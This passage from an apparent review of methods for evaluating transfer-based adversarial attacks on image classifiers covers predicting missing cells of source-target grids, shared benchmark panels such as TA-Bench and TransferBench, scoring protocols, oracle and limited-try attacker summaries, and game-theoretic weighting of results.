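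Among classifiers, the maps correctly separated groups with strong and weak transfer. Pairs of ordinary models, like the mixed pairs described earlier, had similarities near zero and weak transfer. This separation helps in choosing which groups to test, but it is weaker evidence that the maps can predict individual cells.

The similarity score for a pair of models is the same in both directions, but transfer rates can differ. PGD attacks from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time, compared with 6.8% in the other direction. Dividing by each target's white-box success rate gives 9.9% and 21.1%, so differences in the targets' vulnerability explain only part of the gap. CKA and gradient similarity are also symmetric, so they cannot predict both directions unless researchers add separate information about the source and the target.

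The problem is clearer with purifiers. All the pairs tested had positive map similarity, but attacks made through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative model, only 7.4% of the time. Attacks made through DDIM, a faster purifier of the same general type, fooled it 63.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a source with few sensitive places, because the target is then less likely to remove the attack. This could help researchers without access to the target, since the choice depends only on the source. But they compared only three source purifiers, and DDIM may have worked well as a source against DiffPure because the two are related.

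### Filling in missing cells

Researchers can also predict transfer without measuring similarity, by looking for patterns in the cells they have run. The simplest method is the additive model:

predicted cell = grand mean + source effect + target effect

A source effect is how far a source's results tend to be above or below the average, and a target effect is the same for a target. Describing a grid of m sources and n targets by its average and these effects takes only m + n − 1 separate values. The 72 × 72 grid that Awad and colleagues judged too large to run has 5,184 cells but would need 143 values.

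Low-rank completion allows for more complicated patterns. It gives each source s and each target t a short list of r hidden scores and predicts

predicted cell = uₛ₁vₜ₁ + uₛ₂vₜ₂ + … + uₛᵣvₜᵣ

An algorithm chooses the scores that best reproduce the known cells. The scores might come to represent properties such as adversarial training, even if nobody labelled the models that way. With r scores per model, an m × n grid requires estimating r(m + n − r) values. With three scores per model, the 72 × 72 grid would need at least 423 filled cells, or 8% of the total, and more in practice because the results contain random error.

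Item response models come from educational testing, where they separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. For transfer, a basic version could be

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θₛ − βₜ − γᵢ

Here p is the probability that image i, attacked on source s, fools target t. The three terms are the strength of the source, the resistance of the target and the difficulty of the image. Because the model accounts for difficulty, researchers could test different images in different cells. Unlike the additive model, it also keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

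### Testing the additive model

Awad and colleagues' four averages for target accuracy after attack allow a simple test. Suppose the researchers had not tested adversarially trained sources on adversarially trained targets:

| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | ? |

With standard targets, using an adversarially trained source lowers accuracy by 6.30 points. The additive model assumes the same difference for adversarially trained targets, so it predicts

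26.58 + 48.09 − 32.88 = 41.79%

The observed accuracy was 13.16%. The prediction is wrong by 28.63 points and makes the defended models look much safer than they are.

The other methods do little better. Low-rank completion with one score per model predicts 38.9%, and the item response formula, applied to these averages without the image term, predicts 40.6%. None of the three known cells pairs two adversarially trained models, so they contain no information about how attacks transfer between such models.

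The same failure appears in the individual results. If all 32 pairs of adversarially trained models are missing, the additive model predicts an accuracy of at least 29.2% for each of them, but the highest that Awad and colleagues observed was 27.8%.

The additive model predicts more accurately when the missing cells are scattered. The next table comes from hiding each of the 128 cells in turn and predicting it from the other 127. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

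| Prediction method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Grand mean only | 16.5 points |
| Additive model | 10.3 points |
| Additive model plus a term for matching training | 5.5 points |

The extra term records only whether the source and target had the same type of training. This is a crude measure of similarity, but it almost halves the error, and it requires knowing only how each model was trained, without access to its internals. CKA or gradient similarity could be added to the predictive model in the same way, with the source and target effects accounting for differences between the two directions of transfer.

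Researchers can estimate that extra term from a few well-chosen cells. Suppose they have run everything except the 32 pairs of adversarially trained models. They then take the images already crafted on the adversarially trained DenseNet121 and test them on the eight adversarially trained targets. Accuracy averages 11.2%, while the additive model predicts 38.8%. Subtracting the difference of 27.6 points from the other predictions gives these averages:

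| Adversarially trained source | Additive prediction | Corrected prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 34.9% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 43.4% | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 50.1% | 22.5% | 21.7% |

Running eight extra tests, without crafting new attacks, corrects most of the error in the averages for the other 24 pairs. The prediction for one of those pairs, attacks from ViT-Tiny on ViT-Base, is still far off, with a corrected accuracy of 27.7% compared with the observed 6.9%. This was the only pair of transformers in the missing group, and the correction doesn't account for their shared design. A researcher using this approach therefore needs to run at least a few cells for every combination of properties that might interact.

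### When a prediction is worth computing

Measuring the similarity between two models sometimes takes as much computation as testing transfer between them. To calculate CKA for a new source, researchers must run each image through it once and then compare the layers. Testing an already crafted image on a target also takes one forward pass, and it measures transfer directly. CKA can save computation only if it lets researchers avoid crafting images on sources they would otherwise have used.

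Using gradient similarity to predict transfer saves little computation when the attack is fast. Measuring similarity requires one gradient per image from the source, and FGSM needs only that gradient to craft an attack. One forward pass through the target then gives the actual result. The saving is much larger for a slow attack such as CW-EOT.

Researchers could instead use a fast attack to choose which model pairs to test with a slow one, since Hwang and colleagues treat transfer itself as a measure of similarity between models. But the best predictor of transfer may change with the attack, as Mamede and colleagues found for AutoAttack and CW-EOT. Running the slow attack on a few pairs that ranked low under the fast one would help catch such differences.

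Limited access to the target is another constraint. Cox and Bunzel designed their rule for developers who are testing their own models and can record every layer's responses. An outside tester usually cannot calculate CKA or the target's gradients. Demontis and colleagues recommend that attackers in this position use simple source models that were strongly regularised, meaning that their training discouraged complicated solutions.

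Miller and Vosoughi found that, for every attack but one, the best stage of training for a given source was the same across targets. An outside tester could therefore choose which version of the source to use by attacking other models that they control.

The CKA thresholds come from 20 convolutional networks and may not apply to other models. Transformers and adversarially trained models could have a different range of scores, so a cutoff of 0.55 might select nearly every source or none. Before using the rule on such models, researchers would have to measure that range and check that attacks from high-scoring sources transfer better. Klause and Bunzel did not find this consistently even among convolutional networks.

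## The case for a fixed shared panel

Even with planned subsets and predictions, each research team still uses its own models, so readers can rarely compare results from two papers. With a shared panel, every team uses the same source models, target models, images and perturbation budget, so their results can be compared. A team with a new attack runs only that attack and adds one row to a common table.

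A fixed shared panel can save many tests because teams can reuse each other's results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built a panel called TA-Bench with ten source models. Each source attacks the other nine and 15 further targets, so evaluating a new attack takes 10 × 24 = 240 tests. Without shared results, a team comparing it with 30 earlier attacks would have to run up to 7,200 more.

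A single row can still take a lot of computation. TA-Bench uses 5,000 images and 100 steps, so even an attack that computes one gradient per step needs 5 million gradients across the ten sources. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, whose public code is called TransferAttack, uses 1,000 images, ten steps and usually one source. The same attack would need only 10,000 gradients with that setup, 500 times fewer, but the result would cover only one source.

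### What the panels contain

Two other panels had different aims. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, widened the range of targets by adding spiking networks, which pass signals in pulses, and dynamic networks, which process parts of an image and stop once a prediction is confident enough. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, grouped attacks by technique to compare similar ones under the same settings.

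| Panel | Attacks | Sources | Targets | Images | Budget | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | over 30 | 10 | 25 | 5,000 | 8/255 | 100 |
| Yu, Gu and colleagues | 12 | 7 | 18 | 5,000 | 16/255 | 40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 23 | mainly ResNet-50 | 15, including 11 defences | 5,000 | 16/255 | 10 or 50 |
| *Devling into Adversarial Transferability* | over 100 | mainly ResNet-50 | 13, including 5 defences | 1,000 | 16/255 | 10 |

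TA-Bench also passes each attacked image through the target's usual resizing and cropping, which many earlier studies skipped. Under a simple attack from ResNet-50, this step raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so skipping it makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is.

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that combine several source models and then query the target to improve the result. The original papers on these attacks used between three and 20 source models, so their published success rates were hard to compare. *TransferBench* tests the attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some settings the sources belong to the target's model family, in others they come from different families, and in others the target is a robust model.

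### What changed under equal conditions

Several reported improvements disappeared once the comparison was fair. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks that alter the image before computing each gradient. DI, an early one, randomly resizes and pads the image. VT, the later technique behind VMI-FGSM, adds random noise to several copies. On attacks from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, VT succeeded 68.62% of the time with 20 copies, while DI succeeded 65.38% of the time with one. With 20 copies, DI's success rate rose to 76.46%. DI also beat the three other later attacks of this type when all used the same number of copies.

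Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about VT using a different test. They compared it with a plain attack that added the same kind of noise and computed the same number of gradients at each step, and the plain attack did better. They found the same for two other attacks, IR and TAIG, which suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging gradients over altered images rather than from each paper's new idea.

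They also built a stronger basic attack by combining several simple techniques: noise, missing patches, resizing, shifting and momentum. The table shows the target models' accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. NAA targets the internal features that matter most to the source model's answer, and RFA uses an adversarially trained source model.

| Method added | Sources | With the simple attack | With the stronger attack |
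|---|---|---|---|
| None | all ten | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| NAA | all ten | 72.65% | 42.60% |
| None | ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| RFA | ResNet-50 | 47.49% | 43.00% |

NAA improved the simple attack by 19 points but did not improve the stronger one. RFA went from a 40-point advantage to a 7-point disadvantage. A few methods still helped. One of them, which samples many variants of the source model, lowered accuracy from 35.70% to 27.09%.

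The 2026 benchmark found the same pattern among newer attacks. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7%, and ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it scored lower. Among attacks that transform the image, DI scored 49.6%, below the later Admix at 56.6%. But DEM, which averages gradients over several copies of the image, resized much as in DI, scored 68.1%. This supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation that DI had looked weak because of the number of copies used.

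It also shows that some progress was real. OPS, one of the newest attacks in that group, scored 91.2%. The benchmark compares attacks at equal steps, so part of OPS's lead may come from extra computation. (These averages include the white-box result on ResNet-50, which raises all of them.)

In TransferBench, Brau and colleagues compared hybrid attacks with a simpler attack. The hybrid attacks use the target's answers to adjust the image or the weight given to each source model. The simpler attack weights every source equally and queries the target only to check whether it has worked. The simpler attack did better, which calls the hybrid attacks into question. Having several attempts seems to have helped more than learning from the target's answers.

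If this holds more widely, researchers can leave many of these attacks out of a grid and avoid crafting adversarial examples separately for every target. Queries still have a use, since the simple version needs them to know when to stop. The result is also only weak evidence about attacks that use queries without source models.

The choice of source models mattered more than the attack method. Attacks often succeeded when the source models came from the target's family, and far less often when they did not. Robust models remained difficult to attack with any method. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) had already argued in *RobustBlack* that earlier benchmarks relied on weak defences, and that the benchmarks' conclusions did not hold for the more robust models in RobustBench.

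### How the choice of models decides the ranking

A shared panel makes results comparable, but the models in it can determine which attack wins. Yu, Gu and colleagues found many pairs of attacks whose ranking reversed when they changed the source or target model. One pair was LinBP and SGM, which both change how gradients are computed through the source network. With ResNet-50 as the source, LinBP fooled the convolutional network DenseNet121 92.88% of the time, compared with 84.62% for SGM. Against the transformer ViT-B/16, SGM succeeded 13.40% of the time and LinBP 9.50%.

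Changing the source model can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. With ResNet-50 as the source and ViT-S/16 as the target, TI, which makes an attack less sensitive to small shifts of the image, scored 6.32% and PGD scored 3.82%. With ViT-B/16 as the source and the same target, PGD led with 57.58%, compared with 39.78% for TI. Yu, Gu and colleagues also found that the order of the attacks changed with the perturbation budget.

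NAA and FIA, another attack on internal features, show how hard it is to name a winner even for one source. All three of the panels that tested this pair used ResNet-50. In TA-Bench, FIA was slightly stronger, leaving the targets with 68.48% accuracy compared with 70.34% for NAA. Zhao and colleagues also found FIA stronger, on all four of their undefended targets. In the 2026 benchmark, the result depended on the target:

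| Attack from ResNet-50 | Three convolutional targets | Four transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| FIA | 59.1% | 24.7% |
| NAA | 52.8% | 31.2% |

These are averages of the benchmark's success rates for individual targets. FIA would rank first on a panel of convolutional networks, and NAA would rank first on a panel of transformers. The three studies also used different budgets and numbers of steps, so their disagreement may not be due only to the choice of targets.

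The same problem affects advice about sources. Li and colleagues recommend transformers, partly because SGM left the targets with 28.80% accuracy when crafted on ViT-B and 31.97% when crafted on ResNet-50. But each average leaves out the source itself, so the two cover slightly different targets. On the eight targets they share, the gap is smaller and hides two large differences in opposite directions:

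| Source | Four convolutional targets | Three transformer targets | MLP-Mixer | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.1% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 29.9% |
| ViT-B | 33.9% | 22.5% | 25.9% | 28.6% |

MLP-Mixer is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer. With one more convolutional target that gave typical results, ResNet-50 would be the better source on average. ViT-B would still have the better worst case, because no target kept more than 37.24% accuracy against its attacks, while one kept 47.66% against those from ResNet-50. Recommending ViT-B therefore makes sense for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, but not for one who expects a convolutional network.

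A panel can also include targets that barely distinguish between attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of the images before any attack. After most attacks, its error rate was between 22% and 25%, so ranking those attacks by their results on this network would mean very little. The exception was RFA, which raised the error rate to 62.0%. This fits the earlier evidence that undefended sources understate the risk to defended targets.

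The ranking of defences also depends on the attack. NRP, a network that cleans images before classification, let through only 3.9% of attacks from CDA, which trains a network to generate perturbations, but 93.3% of attacks from PI, a method based on momentum. DiffPure let through 62.0% of the CDA attacks and 20.4% of the PI attacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each defence works best on perturbations like those used in its own design or training. A panel with only one type of attack could therefore make either defence look much better than the other.

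### Three scoring rules, three winners

Yu, Gu and colleagues propose three ways to score an attack against a whole panel. They call them protocols:

- **Protocol 1** averages the outputs of all the target models and checks whether the combined answer is wrong.
- **Protocol 2** counts how many models each image fools, then averages this over the images.
- **Protocol 3** counts an image as a success only if it fools every model.

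A small invented example shows how much the rule matters. Three attacks each alter the same two pictures of cats, and three models classify each altered picture as "cat" or "dog". The table gives the probability each model assigns to "dog", so a value above 50% means the attack fooled that model.

| Attack | Picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
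| A | second | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | both | 55% | 55% | 5% | 38% |
| C | both | 95% | 45% | 45% | 62% |

The scores are:

| Attack | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.5 models | **50%** |
| B | 0% | **2 models** | 0% |
| C | **100%** | 1 model | 0% |

Each attack does best under one protocol. Attack C does best under Protocol 1 because one model that is very confident in a wrong answer outweighs two that are still correct. Attack B fools the most models, but only just. Attack A is the only one that fools all three models with the same picture.

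Protocol 1 also depends on whether researchers average probabilities or logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Yu, Gu and colleagues describe it one way in one place and the other way in another. The choice can change the combined answer. Suppose three models classify an image as "cat" or "dog", and one gives "dog" a probability of 99.9% while the other two give it 20%. The average probability of "dog" is 46.6%, so the combined answer is "cat". Averaging the logits gives "dog", because logits put more weight on extreme confidence.

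The choice of protocol also changed which attack ranked higher in their real results. From ResNet-50, LinBP fooled an average of 8.29 of the 18 models and SGM fooled 7.74. But SGM fooled the combined model with 21.62% of its images, compared with 13.44% for LinBP, and fooled all 18 models with 1.22%, compared with 0.52%. The 18 models include ResNet-50 itself, so both averages include an easy white-box success for nearly every image.

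Yu, Gu and colleagues take the low scores on their benchmark as evidence that earlier studies overestimated transfer. Their results for individual targets support this, since attacks from convolutional networks rarely fooled transformers. The Protocol 3 scores are weaker evidence because an attack must fool every model to count, which gets harder with each model added. If an attack had an independent 80% chance of fooling each of 18 models, it would fool all of them only 1.8% of the time.

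### How panels age

A panel is useful partly because it stays the same while researchers keep publishing new models. In 2023, Li and colleagues already thought it unwise for an attacker to rely on ResNet, VGG and Inception networks. Three years later, the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* still used ResNet-50 as its main source. For attacks built on several models at once, it used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.

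Testing an attack only on older source models can give the wrong impression of its strength. In TA-Bench, LinBP was among the strongest attacks when Li and colleagues used ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, as the source model. It left the targets with 18.81% accuracy, and the lowest accuracy from any combination was 18.61%. Tests of LinBP on only the older networks would have missed this.

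Testing more targets doesn't make up for a narrow choice of sources. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) tested a method for improving existing attacks on 12 targets, including convolutional networks and transformers. A study that crafted attacks on a single network and tested them on 41 targets would cover more of the models an attacker might target than one that used ResNet-50 and VGG-19 as sources and tested on 12, but its results would apply only to attackers who use that one source.

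The smaller study's two source models could be unrepresentative. With TA-Bench's simple attack, FIA beat NAA from only two of the ten source models, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. A study using only those two would have recommended FIA, although NAA was stronger from the other eight.

Many of the 41 architectures may also be similar. If 30 are convolutional networks, the average mostly describes convolutional networks. Neither design represents the models that companies use unless researchers know how common each type is. The 41-target study is better for estimating how exposed different models are to one known source. Having several different sources matters more when deciding which attack is strongest, so counting targets alone would be misleading.

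Panels can also become easier to beat because researchers adjust their methods to them. An attack developer who tries many settings and keeps the best-scoring one may have found a setting that suits those particular targets. Defences can fit a panel too. PubDef trains a classifier on attacks from 24 public models, so testing it with the same models as sources could make it look safer than it is. Zhao and colleagues' attacks succeeded against it between 47.0% and 99.3% of the time, but they used a budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 in PubDef's original tests, so these results don't show how much protection it gives at the smaller budget.

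### Keeping a panel current

Holding out some target models is the most direct way to address overfitting. Li and colleagues chose the settings for each attack using their ten main models and a separate set of 500 images, then tested the attacks on 15 models they had not used for tuning. Most conclusions held, but the best combination changed to LinBP with ConvNeXt-B as the source model. Because these 15 models are now public, later developers can tune their attacks on them. The organisers of a stricter panel would keep some targets private and run all the tests themselves.

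Version numbers would help because the same model name can refer to different weights. The widely used library torchvision has released new weights for its ResNet models, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* recommends the new weights. Results from the new weights are not comparable with results from the old ones, even though papers may call both models "ResNet-50". A panel therefore needs to record the exact weights, image files and preprocessing as well as the model names.

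Benchmarks also change. The TransferBench abstract gives 17 settings, while Brau and colleagues list 16 on the project's website. Their software lets a researcher plug in a new attack and select a named scenario, which makes a test easier for others to repeat if the paper reporting it also gives the version used.

Some projects share finished attacks as well as code. X-TransferBench, according to Ecosyste.ms' *X-Transfer Attacks* page, offers a collection of universal perturbations, each a single pattern that can work on many images. A researcher with a new target can apply these patterns without crafting any. But the page listed no formal releases of the repository, so a paper that used the collection would need to identify the exact files.

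Organisers could also replace some models at regular intervals and keep the rest so that new results can be compared with old ones. Li and colleagues designed TA-Bench so that others could easily add models, and Yu, Gu and colleagues planned to expand their own benchmark. Adding models keeps a panel current but makes it larger unless organisers remove old ones.

Targets can be changed more often than sources because testing a new target on saved images takes much less computation than adding a source. With 30 attacks on TA-Bench's ten sources, adding a target takes 1.5 million forward passes, while adding a source takes the equivalent of about 45 million, even if each attack computes only one gradient per step. Organisers could therefore replace several targets every year and still have results for every old attack, while changing the sources only when new kinds of model become common.

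## How to summarise a grid: the average, the strongest attacker and the margin of error

A target's column in the grid holds one success rate for every source, and most readers want a single number from it. The average describes an attacker who picks a source at random, while the maximum describes one who always picks the best source. The two can differ so much that the same model looks fairly safe by one and badly exposed by the other. The three protocols that Yu, Gu and colleagues proposed for shared panels don't help in choosing between them, because they combine results across targets, not sources.

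### The same detectors at 7% and at 64%

Mamede and colleagues calculated both kinds of summary for their 60 deepfake detectors. For the maximum, they imagined an oracle attacker, who knows in advance which source and attack will work best on each image. The oracle's success rate against a target t is

oracle ASR = (images that at least one eligible source and attack turns into an error) / (images that t classified correctly before the attack)

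The table gives the averages over all 60 targets:

| Summary | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the 59 other detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Strict oracle | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Self-excluding oracle | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The self-excluding oracle can use every detector except the target. The strict oracle excludes any source that has the target's backbone, or whose training data included all the manipulated images in the target's training set. This rules out every detector trained on all four kinds of manipulation. It leaves 30 sources for a target trained on one kind of manipulation and 40 for a target trained on all four. With two attacks, the strict oracle has 60 or 80 altered versions of each image to select from.

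The strict rule still allows sources that share the target's pretraining, and half of the eligible sources do. Shared pretraining was the property that mattered most for CW-EOT. Allowing these sources is reasonable for the many detectors that start from public weights, but 64.48% is probably too high for a detector with private pretraining.

Having two attacks adds little to the gap between the average and the oracle, which comes mostly from choosing separately for each image. Adding AutoAttack to CW-EOT raised the strict oracle by less than two points. Based on the three rates in that row, CW-EOT could also turn about 94% of the images vulnerable to AutoAttack into errors.

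### Why more sources give a higher maximum

An extra source can raise an oracle's success rate but never lower it. If n sources each succeed with probability p, and their successes are independent, the oracle's rate is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten sources each fool the target on 10% of images, independently of one another, at least one of them succeeds on about 65% of images. This is the oracle's rate, and it stays at 10% if all ten fool the target with exactly the same images. The average is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether an attacker would gain by trying another source.

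The deepfake detectors fall between these extremes. Thirty independent sources with a success rate of 19.52% would give an oracle rate of 99.9%. Mamede and colleagues found 62.59% for CW-EOT, which four or five independent sources would have reached. The comparison is rough, because the 19.52% covers all 59 sources and the average over the eligible ones is probably lower. It still shows that the sources' successes overlap heavily and that some images are hard to turn into errors with any source.

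A team that tests five sources will usually report a lower oracle rate than a team that tests 50, even for the same target, so rates from different studies are not comparable unless the pools of sources are similar. Publishing the rate for random pools of 5, 10 and 20 sources, as well as for the full pool, would let readers compare studies at equal pool sizes.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can't expect to reach the oracle's rate, because they don't know which version of each image to send, so Mamede and colleagues describe their oracle figures as upper bounds. But an attacker who can keep submitting versions until one works reaches that rate with at most 80 submissions per image. Whether the oracle is realistic depends on how many failed submissions the attacker can tolerate.

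### Attackers with a limited number of tries

Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that many attackers can't risk even one failure. Their example is a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system. An 80% chance of success is not good enough if failure means arrest. They conclude that transfer is not much of a threat from such attackers, because nobody can reliably predict whether a particular image will fool a particular model. Someone uploading a fake video to a website, by contrast, may be able to upload another version if the site rejects it.

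A grid can cover both cases if researchers report the success rate for k tries. Suppose an attacker has n altered versions of an image, m of which would fool the target. If the attacker submits k of them, chosen at random, the chance that at least one works is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

If c of an image's n adversarial versions work, the chance that at least one of k versions picked at random works is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For an image with 30 versions, three of which work, the chance is 10% with one try, 43% with five and 72% with ten. Averaging this chance over all the images gives the ordinary average when k = 1 and the oracle's rate when k = n. Researchers can calculate it without extra runs if they have recorded which images succeeded in each cell.

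Attackers can also do better than chance by choosing the source carefully. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, measured how much this helps. They used 48 ImageNet classifiers and 100 images that all 48 classified correctly, and excluded sources with an architecture similar to the target's. They didn't fix a budget. For each image, they took the direction of change that an attack found on the source and measured how far the image had to move in that direction to fool the target. They then compared that distance, d, with the distances that a direct attack and a query attack needed:

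score = (total d for query attack − total d for transfer) / (total d for query attack − total d for direct attack)

A score of 1 means that the transferred attack is as good as a direct attack, and 0 means that it is only as good as a query attack that never uses a source model. If the query attack needs a distance of 10, the direct attack 1 and the transferred attack 5.5, the score is 0.5. The table shows the results for three attacks designed to transfer:

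| How the attacker chooses | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source at random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| By similarity to the target, using 200 queries | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| By testing on the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| By both methods | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best source for each image | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Three sources at random, attacked together | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

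With a random source, all three attacks did worse than the query attack. In the third row, the attacker crafts a version of the image on each source, tests it on the other models they own, and keeps the version that fools those models with the smallest change. This closes between 62% and 79% of the gap between a random source and the best source for each image, without querying the target. Adding 200 queries to find the source most similar to the target barely improves the result.

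These scores somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Maho and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows exactly how far to move each image. In practice, finding that distance takes a few queries to the target. Still, every method of choosing a source did better than picking one at random with all three attacks, which suggests that the average over single sources underestimates a competent attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can also attack three random sources together, and with DI or TAIG this worked better than carefully choosing one.

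Another option is to report the best single source, the one with the highest success rate over all the images. An attacker could find it with a few test images and then use it for every attack. Its success rate is lower than the oracle's because it isn't the best source for every image. In the DI tests, the leading source was the best choice for only about 60% of images.

The highest rate in a column is also probably partly due to luck. Suppose 264 combinations of source and attack all have a true success rate of 30%, and a team tests each on 1,000 images. If the errors were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 34%. Researchers can avoid this overestimate by choosing the best combination on half of the images and reporting its success rate on the other half.

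### Counting only the sources an attacker could obtain

A maximum is easier to defend when an attacker could really have every source in the pool. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defines an attacker who can download any public model trained for the same task but can't train or fine-tune one. The attacker can submit some altered images to the target, but not the long series of queries that a query attack needs. The reasoning is that companies can block query attacks by other means, such as limiting how many images a user can submit, while attacks from downloaded models still need few resources and are hard to block.

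For each of three datasets, the team chose 24 source models, 12 with ordinary training and 12 with some form of robust training. Most of the ordinary models came from the public libraries Hugging Face and timm, and the robust ones from RobustBench. The team looked for varied architectures and training methods, and tried to avoid picking two models with the same architecture or from the same paper. Where public ordinary models were hard to find, the team trained a few, which goes slightly beyond what the attacker they assumed could do.

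The 24 sources and 11 attacks give 264 combinations. Sitawarin and colleagues report the target's accuracy under the single most damaging combination, applied to every image. They justify this choice by noting that an attacker could find a good source with a method like that of Maho and colleagues. Choosing the most damaging combination separately for each image would do at least as much damage, and probably more.

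| Target's accuracy under the strongest combination | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same architecture | 68.8% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |

PubDef trains on PGD attacks from only three or four of the 24 source models, one for each type of training. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 70.6% against just those attacks, and 7.6 points lower when the test covered all 264 combinations. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 1.7 points.

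The mix of sources in the pool matters more than their number. Training a CIFAR-10 version of PubDef without a source that resists image corruption, such as blur and noise, lowered its accuracy under the strongest attack by 31.7 points. If the test pool had also lacked corruption-resistant sources, nobody would have noticed the weakness. Whichever type of source was left out of training, the strongest attack came from that type. A pool of public models therefore needs at least one source for each training method used in the models attackers can download, and it needs updating as new models appear.

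This summary doesn't cover every attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough money could collect data and train a private source model. For a target worth that much effort, researchers would have to add such models to the pool.

### Weighting cells by what each side would choose

An ordinary average gives every cell the same weight, including those that no sensible attacker or defender would choose. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to work out how often each side should choose each option. In their game, the attacker crafts images on either an ordinary or a defended source, and the defender deploys either an ordinary or a defended model. The attacker wants the target's error rate to be as high as possible and the defender wants it to be as low as possible. For VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack that uses momentum, the error rates on ImageNet were:

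| Attacker's source | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If both sides choose at the same time, neither has a single best choice. A defender who always used a defended model would face an attacker with a defended source, and could then do slightly better by switching to an ordinary model (34.84% instead of 36.41%). The attacker would respond by switching to an ordinary source, and so on. The solution is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. If the attacker uses an ordinary source with probability a, the defender's two options have the same error rate when

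58.16a + 34.84(1 − a) = 30.01a + 36.41(1 − a)

This gives a = 5.28%, so the attacker uses a defended source 94.72% of the time. By the same calculation, the defender uses a defended model 78.47% of the time. The resulting error rate is 36.07%.

In the leader-follower version, the defender announces the choice and the attacker then responds. The defender does best by choosing a defended model, and the attacker responds with a defended source, giving an error rate of 36.41%. Announcing the choice therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, it raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. Differences this small could easily change with another defended source, since the calculations use a single model per dataset to represent all of them.

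The weights affect the error rate much more than openness does. In the simultaneous game on ImageNet, the cell with two defended models gets 74% of the weight and the cell with two ordinary models gets 1%. On CIFAR-10, both sides always choose a defended model, so one cell gets all the weight and the error rate is 29.47%. Weighting the four cells equally would give 39.9% for ImageNet and 40.1% for CIFAR-10, which would hide a difference of more than six points between the datasets' error rates in the game. More than half of the CIFAR-10 average would also come from a pairing that neither side would choose.

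The solution also depends on what the cells measure. These error rates include mistakes made without any attack, which are 28.34% for defended ImageNet models and 24.22% for ordinary ones. If the cells contain only the extra errors that the attack causes, the defended model is better for the defender whatever the attacker does, so the defender has no reason to choose at random. Counting all errors makes sense for a company that cares about total mistakes, but it measures the attack's effect less directly.

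The result also depends on which options the game allows. Sitawarin and colleagues set up a game in which the defender chose among four models, each trained to resist attacks from one of four sources. When both sides used their best mixture, accuracy was 73.0%. They then trained one model against all four sources, and its accuracy was at least 90.4% against each. A defender who could train such a model would have had no use for the weights from the first game.

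Few researchers know enough about real attackers and defenders to fix the weights in advance. Reporting a separate average for each combination of ordinary and defended models, as Awad and colleagues do, is safer and lets readers apply their own weights. The game also gives a reason to leave weak attacks out of the average. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose among all nine attacks on ImageNet, the solution used only two.

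### The margin of error of an average

Any average over a grid depends partly on which models happened to be in it. For a full grid with S sources, T targets and N inputs, the variance of the average is

σₛ²/S + σₜ²/T + σₛₜ²/(ST) + input term

σₛ is the standard deviation of the source effects, which measures how much some sources are generally better than others. σₜ is the same for targets, and σₛₜ measures how much particular pairs depart from what their source and target would predict. The standard error is the square root of the total. The first three terms follow from a more general formula that Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives for tables with missing cells.

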